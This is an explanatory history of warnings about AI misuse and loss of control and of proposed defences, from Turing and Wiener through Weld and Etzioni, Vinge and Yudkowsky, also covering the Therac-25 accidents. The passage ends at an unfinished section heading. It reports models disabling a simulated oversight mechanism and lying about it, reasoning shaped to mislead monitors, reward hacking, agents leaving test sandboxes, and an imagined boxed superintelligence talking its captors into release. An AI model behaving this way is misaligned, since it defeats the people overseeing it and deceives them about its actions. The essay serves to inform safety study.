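# Warnings about AI misuse and loss of control, and the defences researchers asked for, from 1950 to 2026

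## What counts as a warning, a defence and adoption

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as writing text, recognising a face or planning a series of actions. Since 1950 researchers and official bodies have warned that people could use AI to do serious harm, or that it could escape human control, and many proposed technical measures against these dangers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, traces the worry about control back to Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, who all helped to found computing. Records largely show whether developers built the proposed protections before AI came into wide use. This question became pressing in July 2026, when AI agents, programs that act over many steps with little supervision, left the test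 environments meant to contain them.

### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with an AI system. The system does what its user wants, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write thousands of convincing fake letters from a bank.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of those responsible for it, and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Suppose a company tells an agent to make its servers run faster. The agent switches off the monitoring program that slows them down, then copies itself to a machine the staff cannot reach. Researchers have seen parts of this behaviour in the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues describe models that, when told to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and later made false statements about what they had done. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for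 severe cases, in which regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. The broader definition given above suits a history better because it includes less severe episodes, which provide most of the evidence.

Misuse and loss of control need different defences. A developer can guard against misuse by screening requests, closing accounts and keeping the model from people who would abuse it, but protection against loss of control has to hold even when the system itself is causing the trouble. Some cases are mixed, since a person could deliberately instruct a system to undermine human oversight. Many failures are neither, because the software does something wrong by accident and stops when somebody turns it off.

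### Models, reinforcement learning and agents

Most of the systems at issue since about 2020 are language models, which are programs that produce text. Developers train a model on a huge amount of text, using an algorithm that adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to make the model better at predicting the next word. Further training on chosen examples and human ratings then turns it into a usable assistant. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

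In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a person or a program scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score only approximates what the developer wants, so the model can learn to score well without achieving the task's purpose, a failure known as reward hacking. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, training on human feedback made a system better at convincing its judges that its answers were right, but no better at answering correctly.

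An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act over many steps, for example by running code or browsing the web. Developers usually build one by connecting a model to ordinary software that gives it memory and tools and feeds the result of each action back to it. An agent may carry out a mistake before anyone looks, unlike a chatbot, which relies on a person to act on its output.

### Warnings and recommendations

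A warning is a claim about harm, for example that a machine could injure the patients it treats. A recommendation names something an engineer could build, such as a second sensor that reports the position of a moving part without going through the computer. As a rough test, an inspector should be able to check whether the thing recommended exists. "Developers should take safety seriously" fails this test, as do most calls for further research.

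A warning and the defence proposed with it deserve separate judgement, because an author may be right about a danger but propose a defence that would not work. Sometimes a danger never arrives in the predicted form, but the proposed defence proves useful for other reasons.

### The defences that recur

Defensive engineering is engineers' term for technical measures, built into or around a system, that reduce the harm from faults, attacks and misuse. Most of the ideas are older than modern AI, and several go back to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper on computer security, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*.

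*Fail-safe design* means building a system so that a failure leaves it in a harmless state. In computer security this means refusing access unless some rule permits it, so that a forgotten rule locks people out instead of letting them in. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* compares this to a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to get in. An *interlock* blocks a dangerous action until a safety condition holds. For example, a microwave oven will not run with its door open.

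*Least privilege*, a principle from 1975, means giving a program only the powers it needs for its job, as summarised in the lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*. An agent that sorts a person's mail needs to read the inbox but not to make payments. How much harm an AI system can do depends heavily on which powers it is given. Bengio and colleagues point out that an agent with access to cloud computing could create new computing resources for itself, which a customer-service chatbot has no opportunity to do.

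*Isolation* goes further and cuts the program off. Saltzer and Schroeder define complete isolation as separating users and programs into compartments, with no flow of information or control between them. In AI work, isolation usually takes the form of a sandbox, a computer environment meant to keep a program's actions from reaching other systems. An isolated agent can do little work in the outside world, but each opening that makes it more useful, such as an internet connection, is also a possible way out. In their 1975 paper, Saltzer and Schroeder also use the term "confinement" for the harder goal of letting a borrowed program use private data while making sure it cannot release them. An agent that reads its owner's mail poses the same problem.

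*Monitoring* means watching a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that a person or another program can step in. People are slow monitors and tend to trust automated output too readily. A program can monitor a model by reading the reasoning the model writes down before it answers, but Bengio and colleagues report that training a model to write harmless-looking reasoning can teach it to mislead the monitor.

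*Red teaming* is having people or programs attack a system to find its faults before others do. It does not fix those faults, and finding none is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Researchers have bypassed a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense, and models are increasingly able to distinguish tests from ordinary use. *Staged release* is publishing a model in steps and watching for harm before each further step. It works best when the developer can reverse a release. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

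### Why safeguards must fail independently

None of these measures is reliable alone, so engineers combine them. *Defence in depth* means using several independent safeguards so that one failure does not cause harm. A chatbot might have a model trained to refuse dangerous requests, separate filters on what users type and what the model writes, and monitoring for suspicious accounts.

The word "independent" carries most of the weight in that definition. Take two safeguards that each miss 1 attack in 10. The chance that an attack gets past both is

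P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

If the two safeguards fail independently, the last term stays at 0.1 and the product is 0.01, so 10 attacks in 1,000 get through. If the same weakness defeats both, the last term is 1 and the product is 0.1, so 100 in 1,000 get through and the second safeguard adds nothing. Even a slight correlation nearly doubles the number that get through in the independent case. A correlation of 0.1 between the two sets of misses, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, gives 0.01 + 0.1 × (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.019, or 19 attacks in 1,000.

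Real attackers make matters worse because they look for attacks that beat both layers at once. AI safeguards can also fail together in obvious ways. Bengio and colleagues note that models from different developers seem to process information in similar ways and so may share vulnerabilities. Requests in a language that is rare in the training data sometimes get past a model's safeguards, and a filter trained on the same mix of languages may well miss them too.

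### Grading adoption: the Therac-25

Four grades describe how far a developer has adopted a recommended defence. The defence is *absent* if there is no sign that anyone built it, and *promised* if the developer has committed to it but not delivered it. It is *partial* if it does some of the job or covers some of the systems, and *in place* if it works wherever it was needed. Each grade needs a note of whether it applied before or after deployment at scale, meaning public or organisation-wide use large enough for one fault to repeat many times.

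A case from outside AI shows how the grades work. The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) sold from late 1982. Its program did not learn, and its operators meant no harm, so the case involves neither misuse nor an AI system out of control. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents.

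The Therac-25 treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong, because a filter on a rotating turntable absorbed so much of it. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the beam could reach the patient unfiltered. The previous model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent such errors. AECL chose not to duplicate all of these on the Therac-25 and relied on software checks, in a program that one person had written. The company's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

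Between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electron. The program could move past data entry before it registered such a quick correction, which could leave the machine with a mix of settings from the two modes. The patient, who should have received 180 rads, probably received between 16,500 and 25,000 in under a second. The burst of radiation overwhelmed the chambers that measured it, so the display showed an underdose. The operator could not see or hear the patient, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken that day. The patient died five months later. A second Tyler patient, overdosed in the same way in April, died within three weeks.

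The Therac-20 contained the same programming error as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, where students practised on a Therac-20, fuses and breakers tripped as often as three times a week when a new class arrived, and nobody knew why. After the Tyler deaths, a physicist there traced the trips to the students' unusual ways of editing the treatment settings. The machine's protective circuits had stopped the beam every time. The two machines differed in other respects, but few accidents allow such a clear comparison of the same fault with and without an independent safeguard.

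People had asked for such a safeguard before the deaths. In September 1985, after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, a consultant to the clinic recommended a turntable sensor that did not depend on the computer. Canada's radiation protection bureau asked for one in November, and the clinic's lawyer asked again in January 1986. AECL did not fit one. It improved the existing switches and the software that read them, and told hospitals that the hazard had fallen by a factor of at least 100,000. Leveson, in the *Medical Devices* appendix to *Safeware*, suggests that the figure may have come from multiplying a switch's failure rate by those of the other interlocks. Such a calculation assumes that the failures are independent, and it left out software errors.

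Leveson and Turner also record the outcomes of other requests, which together cover all four grades. Every grade comes after deployment at scale.

| Defence | Who asked for it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Turntable sensor independent of the computer | Clinic's consultant, September 1985; Canadian regulator, November 1985 | Absent until 1987, then in place |
| Full shutdown after a dose-rate fault, with no one-key restart | Canadian regulator, November 1985 | Partial in early 1986: AECL cut the permitted restarts from five to three |
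| Push-button switch for selecting energy and mode | Hospitals using the machine, 1987 | Promised in July 1987, for after the main repairs |
| Printed record of the machine's actions, for diagnosing faults | Hospitals using the machine, March 1987 | Absent: AECL said the computer had too little memory |

A turntable sensor alone might not have saved the Tyler patients. The 1987 repairs included a more general protection, a hardware circuit that shut off the beam after a single pulse of dangerous strength, whatever the cause. By then the US Food and Drug Administration had concluded that software alone could not assure the machine's safety. Thirty years after the accidents, however, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that engineers still fit.

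### What outsiders can see

Grading is limited mainly because outsiders see mostly what developers disclose. After the first Tyler overdose, the hospital's physicist asked AECL about other cases. By the physicist's account, the company's staff knew of none, although AECL had investigated the Hamilton injury the previous summer. Anyone grading the Therac-25 in early 1986 from AECL's letters to hospitals would have rated it far too highly. Even with internal government memos, court depositions and letters, many of them not public, Leveson and Turner could not get detailed information about how AECL had developed its software.

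This problem is greater with AI. According to Bengio and colleagues, the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, test and safeguard most of the leading models, and least about systems that companies use only internally. Some of this secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets. California and the European Union have begun to require certain disclosures, but as of early 2026 there was no standard outside audit of whether companies followed their own safety policies. A defence graded "absent" may therefore exist without outsiders knowing about it, and one graded "in place" may rest on the developer's word. Grades are more reliable when a regulator, a court or an independent tester has examined the system.

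## Warnings from the first computer scientists, 1950 to 1976

The earliest warnings about AI concerned machines that nobody had yet built. In a BBC radio talk in June 1951, Maurice Wilkes, who designed Cambridge University's computer, said that the electronic digital computers then working could be counted on the fingers of one hand. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) reconstructs that talk and four others, including one by Alan Turing. For the next 25 years, people who warned about AI argued mostly from first principles. Their main evidence was a program that learned to play checkers and, later, a simple chatbot.

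### Turing on machines taking control

Turing worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in 1936. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, broadcast on 15 May 1951, he argued that such a computer can do the work of any other calculating machine, so if the brain is a sort of machine, a suitably programmed computer could behave like a brain. It might also think better than people do, a danger Turing called "remote but not astronomically remote". He thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

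In a second talk that year, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing went further and argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip human ability, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's Victorian novel *Erewhon*.

It is hard to know how literally Turing meant this. According to Oxford University Press (2018), he satirised both hopes and fears about intelligent machines, and once told the press that another machine would be the best audience for a machine's sonnet. He did not explain in either talk how reasoning better would give machines power over people, or what harm they would then do.

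### Wiener on a mistaken purpose, noticed too late

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) argued that a machine could do great damage while following its makers' instructions.

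His argument starts from the premise that a learning machine can find strategies its maker did not foresee. The evidence was a checkers program by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM. Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), describes how such a program works. It gives each legal move a score and plays the move with the highest:

score = (a × command of the board) + (b × mobility) + (c × number of pieces)

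After a run of games, the program adjusts the weights a, b and c to favour the positions that led to wins. Wiener mentions 9:4:4 and 10:3:2 as possible weights. Suppose one move rates 2 for command and 0 for the other two measures, and another rates 1, 1 and 2. With weights of 9:4:4, the moves score 18 and 21, so the program plays the second. With 10:3:2, they score 20 and 17, so it plays the first. The programmer wrote the rule for adjusting the weights but did not choose the new move.

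Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, checkers programs could clearly beat the people who had written them. In the 1964 book he added that Samuel, who had written one such program, was no expert at checkers and could beat the program again with a little more instruction and practice. The program had surprised Samuel without exceeding the limits of human play.

Wiener's next premise is that people cannot judge a machine's actions as fast as it performs them. People may be able to understand any machine they build, but perhaps only long after it has finished its task. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because the nerves do not signal where the limbs are. An operator may likewise have a working off switch but not know when to use it until it is too late.

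The last premise is that a machine pursues the goal it has, even if its owner meant something else. Wiener illustrated this with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes on a talisman for £200. His son dies in an accident at work, and the employer sends the family £200. Together, the premises imply that people may discover an error in the stated purpose only after the damage is done. Wiener wrote that people who start a machine they cannot effectively interrupt "had better be quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want.

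Wiener warned about using learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear missiles. Such a machine could not train on real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to train on a war game, with rules for what counts as winning. If those rules left out something the country cared about, the machine could find a policy that won the game but destroyed the country, which developers would now call reward hacking. In 1964 Wiener wrote that such a machine would pursue victory even if that meant exterminating its own side, unless the programmers had included survival in the definition of victory. Human experts could not be relied on to catch the omission, because nobody had experience of a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons.

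Wiener's reasoning holds up well, but two of his examples are weaker than the argument. One is an automated factory that makes bottles at full speed until the unsold stock bankrupts its owner, who should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner had enough time to notice the unsold bottles, so the danger comes from a lack of inspection rather than from speed. Wiener moved towards that view in *God and Golem, Inc.*, where he wrote that catastrophe becomes much more likely when nobody can inspect the process before it reaches its goal. The other example is a war machine, which he had no evidence that anyone was building. He wrote only that he knew of nothing to contradict the assumption that the United States, the Soviet Union or both were toying with the idea.

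### Samuel's refutation

Samuel replied in *Science* in September 1960, and Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces the core of the reply. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, only what people have put into it comes out. He argued that its apparent intentions are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by the programmer's rules. Anyone who thinks otherwise, in his view, must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. He also held that a complete gap must always remain between carrying out human wishes, however elaborately, and developing a will of one's own.

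This was a serious objection, and Samuel was the person best placed to make it because he had written the program on which Wiener's case relied. He had chosen its learning method, and its only goal was to win at checkers. It could not develop any other. Samuel's position also had a long history. Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician who wrote about Charles Babbage's planned computer, had said that the machine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Jones recounts that the physicist Douglas Hartree repeated the point in the 1951 broadcasts.

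Samuel's reply answers part of Wiener's article. Wiener had compared intelligent machines to a clever Greek slave who dominates a dull Roman master, and had written that the machine takeover Butler foresaw was coming "nearer and nearer", but nothing in a checkers program suggested that a machine had ambitions.

But Wiener's main argument does not require a machine with a will of its own. His war-game computer follows its programmers' rules exactly, and the catastrophe is one of Samuel's "subsidiary intentions", derived by an approved rule from a badly chosen goal. Nine years earlier, in reply to Lovelace, Turing had agreed that a machine can do only what people order it to do, but added that people might not know what the consequences of their orders will be. Samuel showed that the programmer remains responsible, but to refute Wiener he also had to show that the programmer would see the consequences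 in time, and his account of machines following rules did not show this. Samuel's closing dilemma would not have troubled Turing, who was willing to regard the brain as a sort of machine.

Samuel's view was sound for the computers of 1960, because a person could stop a checkers program at any moment and lose nothing. Wiener was writing about what would happen if people gave faster learning machines more important work.

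Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In March 1981, 17 years after Wiener's death, he drafted comments on one of Wiener's older papers for P. R. Masani, a mathematician at the University of Pittsburgh. Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener in his later years had "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He thought Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified and that computers had done a great deal of good.

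The same drafts show that Samuel's views were closer to Wiener's than Samuel supposed. Samuel quoted with approval Wiener's remark from the early 1950s that the dangers of machines were only "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". A badly stated purpose is one such shortcoming. The absence of a disaster by 1981 was weak evidence against Wiener's argument, because people had entrusted few important decisions to learning machines by then.

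### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the Second World War, worried about a different process, in which machines design ever better machines. He sketched it in a 1959 lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, and gave it its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, which could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

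Good thought the explosion would unquestionably follow, but whether it does depends on how large each improvement is. If each machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, then after 50 generations the latest machine is about 117 times as capable as the first (1.1^50). If improvements instead get harder to find, and each gain is half the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), capability levels off at about 21% above the starting point, however many generations follow. Good gave no strong reason to expect the first pattern over the second. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

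Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is close to circular, because people would learn how to control the machine by asking it, but could trust its answer only if they already controlled it. Good offered no way to make a machine docile. In 1959 he had said that the outcome could be utopia or human extermination, and that the important thing would be to give machines the aim of serving people. This restates Wiener's problem of giving a machine the correct purpose, but Good described higher stakes and went into less detail.

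Good still did not want to slow down. His 1965 paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Anyone who believes this has a reason to skip safeguards that take time, and Good does not address this conflict in the paper. He later came to doubt the claim. According to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good wrote in a 1998 autobiographical note that he suspected the word "survival" should be "extinction".

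### Weizenbaum on what computers should not do

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, worried more about what people would hand over to machines than about machines harming people. In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out key words in what a user typed and turning them into questions, without understanding any of it. Weizenbaum recalled in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that his secretary, who had watched him write the program, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Some psychiatrists proposed using similar programs to treat patients.

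Weizenbaum distinguished deciding, which a program can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgement formed by living a human life. He argued that people should not give a computer the job of a judge or therapist, even if it could reach the same verdicts or conclusions. He objected in particular to using computers in roles that require respect, understanding and love between people, and to uses whose side effects were irreversible and hard to foresee.

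He also took up Wiener's point about understanding. Programmers who had since left had built up many large programs patch by patch, and no one person still knew how they worked. Organisations relied on these programs anyway, and managers could blame the computer for the results. Wiener had written in 1964 that one motive for automation was the wish to pass responsibility for a dangerous decision to a device that seems objective. On this account, a program that neither learns nor resists anyone can still cause serious harm if people stop questioning its output. This is not strictly loss of control, but it removes the human check that most remedies for loss of control rely on.

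John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", called Joseph Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* moralistic and incoherent in his review. Weizenbaum wanted people to leave some systems unbuilt rather than rely on an engineering remedy. An inspector could check this in a clear case, such as an automated therapist, but his line between permitted and forbidden work was often vague.

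### The few proposals an engineer could use

In the May broadcast, Turing mentioned a safeguard in passing, saying that people might keep machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". He did not say who would do this or how they would recognise the moment, and his point was that humanity would feel humbled even so. Every computer already had a power switch, but operators lacked the information that Wiener's ataxia comparison called for. Formal study of whether a capable machine would let anyone use the switch began only in the 2010s.

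Turing's scheme for teaching a machine was specific enough for an engineer to build. A schoolmaster would train the machine with two keys, one standing for pleasure and one for pain. A mechanic who suspected a fault could return it to an earlier state and have the lessons repeated. Turing meant the keys to make the machine intelligent, and he separated the teacher from the mechanic to show that nobody had cheated by building in the answers, so neither was a safety measure.

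Wiener demanded that machines be given the right purpose but offered no method for ensuring it. Writing national survival into the rules of a war game is a concrete fix, but only for an omission that somebody has already noticed. He saw the same limit in fail-safe design, such as a pump that empties itself instead of exploding when it breaks. Wiener wrote that the technique has very little value against a danger nobody has recognised, so it may be necessary but can never be enough.

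Wiener was more practical about keeping people involved. He said he would not care to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle for taking over if it headed for a tree. An inspector could check for that handle, and the driver could see when to use it. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, he said that people making decisions about nuclear weapons needed systems that would show them the results of pushing the button in many different circumstances, and when not to push it.

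The most developed proposal, and the closest to something an engineer could have built from the written description, concerned machine translation. Wiener suggested that a program offer several versions of each sentence and that an expert translator choose among them, teaching the machine as a schoolteacher teaches pupils. To test the results, one machine would translate an English text into Danish, a second would translate it back, and a person who knows English would judge whether the meaning was unchanged. He wanted the same arrangement for medical diagnosis, where he warned that a machine left to finish the job alone would sooner or later cause "much ill health and many deaths". The method resembles the training of language models on human ratings. In both cases the program may learn only to produce what its critic approves of, a weakness Wiener did not discuss.

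### Few machines and little alarm

Hardly any systems existed in which to install such defences, and early computers were unreliable. Cambridge's machine contained 3,000 valves, the glass tubes used before transistors, and in its first days it typically ran for only minutes between failures. Someone had suggested linking two identical computers so that the calculation would stop whenever their results differed. Jones reports that Wilkes opposed this in 1951 because extra equipment would bring extra breakdowns, and a safeguard built from unreliable parts can indeed make the whole system less reliable.

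By 1964 computers were doing bookkeeping and selling tickets, but programs that learned were mostly playing games, and machine translation was too poor for important work. MIT was then building a system for more than a hundred people to use at once, which *U.S. News & World Report* described as the world's biggest and most complex computer system. The defences that Turing and Wiener had in mind for learning machines were still absent in 1976, but no such machine had been deployed at scale, so their absence is little evidence of whether developers were negligent.

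The press was more excited than the field. According to Oxford University Press, newspapers found the pilot model of Turing's early computer design "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb" when it first went on show. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, published in *Fortune*, Burck (1964) placed the worry in a long line of stories from the sorcerer's apprentice to Frankenstein's monster. These comparisons made it easy to treat the warnings as folklore, and Wiener's own use of genies and talismans probably made it easier. Martin Armstrong, who reviewed Turing's May broadcast for the BBC's magazine *The Listener*, said he was not frightened by the idea of a thinking machine, which he considered a misuse of words.

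Several founders of AI, McCarthy included, wanted to keep it separate from Wiener's cybernetics. Good remarked in 1965 that people seldom discussed machines designing better machines, except in science fiction. Robert Fano, who led the MIT project, thought that trying to stop computer technology was like trying to stop a river, and that the sensible course was to build dams and control the flow. He saw irresponsible users as the danger and compared the computer to a knife. This worry about misuse leaves out Wiener's case, in which users mean well but ask for the wrong thing.

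## The first designs for safe autonomous programs, 1993 to 2009

By the early 1990s a few laboratories had programs that could work out how to carry out an order. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, studied "softbots", or software robots, which took a goal from a user and chose the computer commands to achieve it. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994), subtitled "a call to arms", argued that society would reject such agents unless researchers found a credible way to make them safe. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) had recently examined what Asimov's stories implied for information technology, and Weld and Etzioni turned part of the rule into something a programmer could implement.

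### Two constraints on a plan

Weld and Etzioni worked with planners, which are programs that take a description of the starting state, a list of possible actions with their effects, and a goal. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and an ordinary one accepts any sequence that does so. If a user tells it to bring a disk below 90% full, it may delete the only copy of a research paper.

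The constraint *dont-disturb(C)* forbids any action that makes a condition C false if C was true at the start. If W₀ is the starting state and Wⱼ is the state after action j, a plan of n actions must satisfy:

if C holds in W₀, then C holds in Wⱼ for every j from 1 to n.

The constraint *restore(C)* is weaker, because C only has to hold again when the plan ends. For example, a softbot that decompresses old mail files to search for a message must compress them again afterwards. A user's order overrides *restore* but not *dont-disturb*. A softbot may therefore leave a condition unrestored if the task requires it, but must refuse a task that it can do only by violating a *dont-disturb* constraint.

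Both constraints are relative to the starting state. If a private file is already open to every user when the softbot starts work, the softbot does not have to restrict access to it. Although this seems lax, it means that no set of *dont-disturb* rules can contradict itself, because an agent that does nothing obeys them all.

### Checking one deletion

Weld and Etzioni's file rule requires every file either to be on backup tape or to remain on the disk. Suppose the softbot must free some space and considers deleting *paper.tex*, which has no backup. Before adding the deletion to its plan, the planner works through these steps:

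1. It compares the effect of the deletion with the rule. The deletion makes "on the disk" false, so it breaks the rule if *paper.tex* is not on tape.
2. It checks whether the effect was already true at the start. If *paper.tex* had never existed, deleting it would change nothing. The file does exist, so the problem remains.
3. It looks for a way to prevent the effect. Some actions have a given effect only in certain circumstances, which the planner can avoid, but a deletion always deletes.
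4. It tries to make the other half of the rule true. Copying *paper.tex* to tape first does this.
5. If there is no tape drive, it drops the deletion and looks for another way to free space. If it finds none, the softbot refuses the order.

| State of *paper.tex* | On tape | On disk | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | No | Yes | Holds |
| Deleted at once | No | No | Broken |
| Copied to tape | Yes | Yes | Holds |
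| Copied, then deleted | Yes | No | Holds |

Checking an action against the rules takes little computation. The work grows with the number of effects the action has, multiplied by the number of conditions in the rules. An action with 10 effects, checked against 100 rules of two conditions each, needs roughly 10 × 200 = 2,000 comparisons. The effect on the whole search is harder to predict, because ruling out actions leaves fewer plans to examine, but the safe plans may be much longer and the search may never finish. Weld and Etzioni still preferred this to a utility function, a formula that scores every outcome, because finding the plan with the best score could mean examining every plan.

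Under *restore*, the planner finds a way to reach the goal before it plans the cleanup, so it may choose a plan that makes a mess it cannot clean up, even when another plan would have made none. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem in the cases they investigated, where most actions were easy to reverse.

### Harms that nobody listed

The method protects only the conditions that somebody has written down, a limit Wiener had also seen in fail-safe design. In another of Weld and Etzioni's examples, a robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway. The planner would reject this plan only if a programmer had listed a clear road among the protected conditions.

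Even when designers list a harm, they may describe it badly. The file rule, for example, would let a softbot free space by emptying *paper.tex*, which destroys the paper without deleting the file. Physical robots may also have difficulty detecting what a rule protects. *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics*, from the rescue robotics centre CRASAR, describes a researcher who told the press that a robot obeyed Asimov's First Law because it could avoid people, when it was actually avoiding sources of heat.

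Weld and Etzioni acknowledged that they also assumed the agent knew everything relevant about the starting state, its actions had predictable results, and nothing else changed the world while it worked. The last condition fails on a shared computer whenever another user saves a file. They also left the "through inaction" half of Asimov's rule largely unsolved, because an agent that had to prevent harm might spend all its time looking for dangers. They suspected users would find such an agent extremely annoying.

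### Vinge against cages and rules

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer at San Diego State University, doubted that any rules would hold once machines became more intelligent than people. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) forecast superhuman intelligence within 30 years and the end of "the human era" shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, but allowed that it might never come, for instance if single brain cells did far more computing than most researchers believed.

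The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining such machines with physical barriers or built-in rules, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge argued that physical barriers would fail. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly, so that the prisoner gets ten years of thought in about five minutes of the captors' time. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually give the captors "helpful advice" that led them to open the door.

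This argument depends on the captors acting on advice they cannot fully check. It is weaker for a machine that may only answer questions with easily verified answers, but such a machine is also less useful.

Vinge objected that built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous versions. Weld and Etzioni's softbot shows how this could happen on a small scale, since without a tape drive it will not free disk space, while a program with fewer restrictions will. Vinge thought laws against building such machines would also fail, because they would only ensure that somebody else built them first. He suggested putting more effort into teams of people and computers, as a path to superhuman intelligence that starts from human minds, but he offered no safeguard that an engineer could build into a machine.

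### Yudkowsky on tests that mislead

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an independent researcher, wrote the chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He distinguished philosophical failure, which is building the wrong thing, from technical failure, which is building something that does not work as its makers expect. He illustrated technical failure with a story he admitted might be apocryphal. In it, researchers trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. The network then classified another 100 photographs perfectly, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

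Yudkowsky applied this to the computer scientist Bill Hibbard's proposal for machines that would learn to recognise human happiness from faces and voices and then pursue it. While such a machine was weak, it could get a high score only by pleasing people. A far more powerful one might get just as high a score by filling the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. Its developers would have seen only good behaviour until they could no longer correct the machine.

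In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework, with one particular kind of neural network. Hibbard was right about the terms, but a machine rewarded for human happiness still needs some way to recognise happiness, and any method could fail in conditions its makers never tested.

Yudkowsky concluded that designers of a very capable AI should not count on being able to monitor it, rewrite it or control its rewards against its will. He thought the indispensable protection was an AI that did not want to do harm, and that without it "no auxiliary defence can be regarded as safe". He did not reject other precautions, but he argued that an AI looking for ways around its safeguards could defeat them all, so they would not fail independently. This argument is persuasive for a machine much more capable than the people guarding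 it, but less so for one at or below human level, which a sandbox or a monitor may well stop.

Yudkowsky expected AI to go from weak to powerful suddenly, and compared Good's intelligence explosion to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads to an average of 0.9994 further improvements, the process dies out after about 1,700 improvements (1 ÷ 0.0006). At 1.0006, it can continue without limit. The reactor crossed a similar threshold while physicists were adding material slowly and steadily. Yudkowsky had no measurement that placed AI on either side of the threshold, and assumed large jumps partly out of caution.

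His chapter gave engineers little they could build. In a 2012 response to a related chapter by Yudkowsky, the philosopher Colin Allen called the warnings sound rules of thumb but compared them to a stockbroker's advice to buy low and sell high. Allen asked where someone who wanted to program a friendly AI should begin.

### Omohundro's drives

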